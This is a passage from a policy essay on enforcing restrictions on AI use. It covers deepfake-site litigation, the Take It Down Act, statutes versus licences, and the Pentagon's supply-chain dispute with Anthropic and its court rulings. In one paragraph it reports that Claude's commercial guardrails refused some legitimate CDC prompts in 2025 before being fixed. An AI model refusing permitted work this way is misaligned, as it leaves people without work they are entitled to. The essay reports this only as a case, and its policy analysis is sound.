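In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. People had visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to Chiu's complaint. Henderson and Lemley write that some of the operators had adapted open image models.

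Chiu sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets government lawyers seek penalties and court orders against businesses that break other laws. The case therefore didn't depend on whether the operators had accepted a licence or whether anyone owned the weights.

In June 2025, Chiu's office announced a settlement with one operator, Briver LLC, which agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. By then, ten of the websites had gone offline or were no longer available in California. No developer is known to have achieved as much with a use restriction, but the case took ten months to produce a modest payment from one company. Closing a website also doesn't stop people from making the pictures at home with downloaded weights.

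The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, also applies to individuals. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Should the rules be in statutes or licences?

Henderson and Lemley think legislatures should decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, rather than leave this to the "private fiat" of developers. They argue that there are good reasons not to enforce many licence terms, because these terms can discourage honest research, limit competition and give companies something like a copyright in material they don't own. A legislature can exempt researchers and give a remedy to the person in the picture instead of the model's developer. A statute would also apply to C.

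They also warn governments not to treat licences as a safeguard before a court has tested them. In 2024, for instance, a US government agency suggested that officials could review and approve a model's licence before the developer released the weights. Such a review might improve the licence's wording, but it wouldn't help A find C or prove a breach.

Legislation is slower than licensing. Stable Diffusion's licence came with the model in August 2022, almost three years before the Take It Down Act. A developer can also write a new restriction for its next model in an afternoon, after something goes wrong with the last one. Henderson and Lemley accept that their approach would leave developers with even fewer ways to prevent misuse.

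Two other objections to statutes are less persuasive, because they apply to licences too. Statutes are national and C may live abroad, but A would also need a court with power over C to enforce a licence. Both statutes and licences are hard to enforce against anonymous people. A public prosecutor can usually deal with both problems better than a developer can, because prosecutors can get search warrants and ask foreign police for help.

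Free speech is a more serious limit in the US. California passed three laws on election deepfakes in 2024, and courts blocked two of them, according to the committee's analysis of SB 1000. A federal judge held that one, which banned certain deceptive election material, violated the constitutional right to free speech. That right restricts only governments, so A's licence can forbid political lies that California isn't allowed to ban.

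A statute is therefore a good substitute for the licence against C's fake news sites only if the articles break some other law, such as fraud or libel law. The EU has more freedom to legislate here. Its AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that a text is AI-written if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it.

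### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments are also customers, and they can reject a developer's restrictions. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms in March 2025. Anthropic's terms forbade using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these terms as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. A program recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the program couldn't block anything.

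The guardrails Anthropic built into the commercial version of Claude had a more noticeable effect. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lawfare reports that the government later defended its treatment of Anthropic partly by citing a fear of undisclosed guardrails in the company's products.

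In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also suggested he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions on use.

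Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government no longer argued that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

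On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job. The majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

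Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch". The majority thought this didn't address the concern, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a company openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

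The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The California judge found that it was retaliating for criticism, while the appeals court found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. They also disagree about whether the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic's side first. Their rulings don't directly contradict each other on the statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other law, which defines supply-chain risk more narrowly.

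New versions, which the majority discusses, give A a kind of control that doesn't depend on copyright, contracts or tamper resistance. A can't change a model it has already delivered, but a customer that wants a better one has to come back, and A can decide what the new model will refuse to do. A has much less influence over a customer that can fine-tune the model itself or easily switch to another developer's, so an army that distrusts its supplier has good reason to prefer open weights.

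The appeals court's ruling also makes it riskier for a developer to insist on restrictions when it sells to the Pentagon. Anthropic made this argument on 13 October, when it asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.
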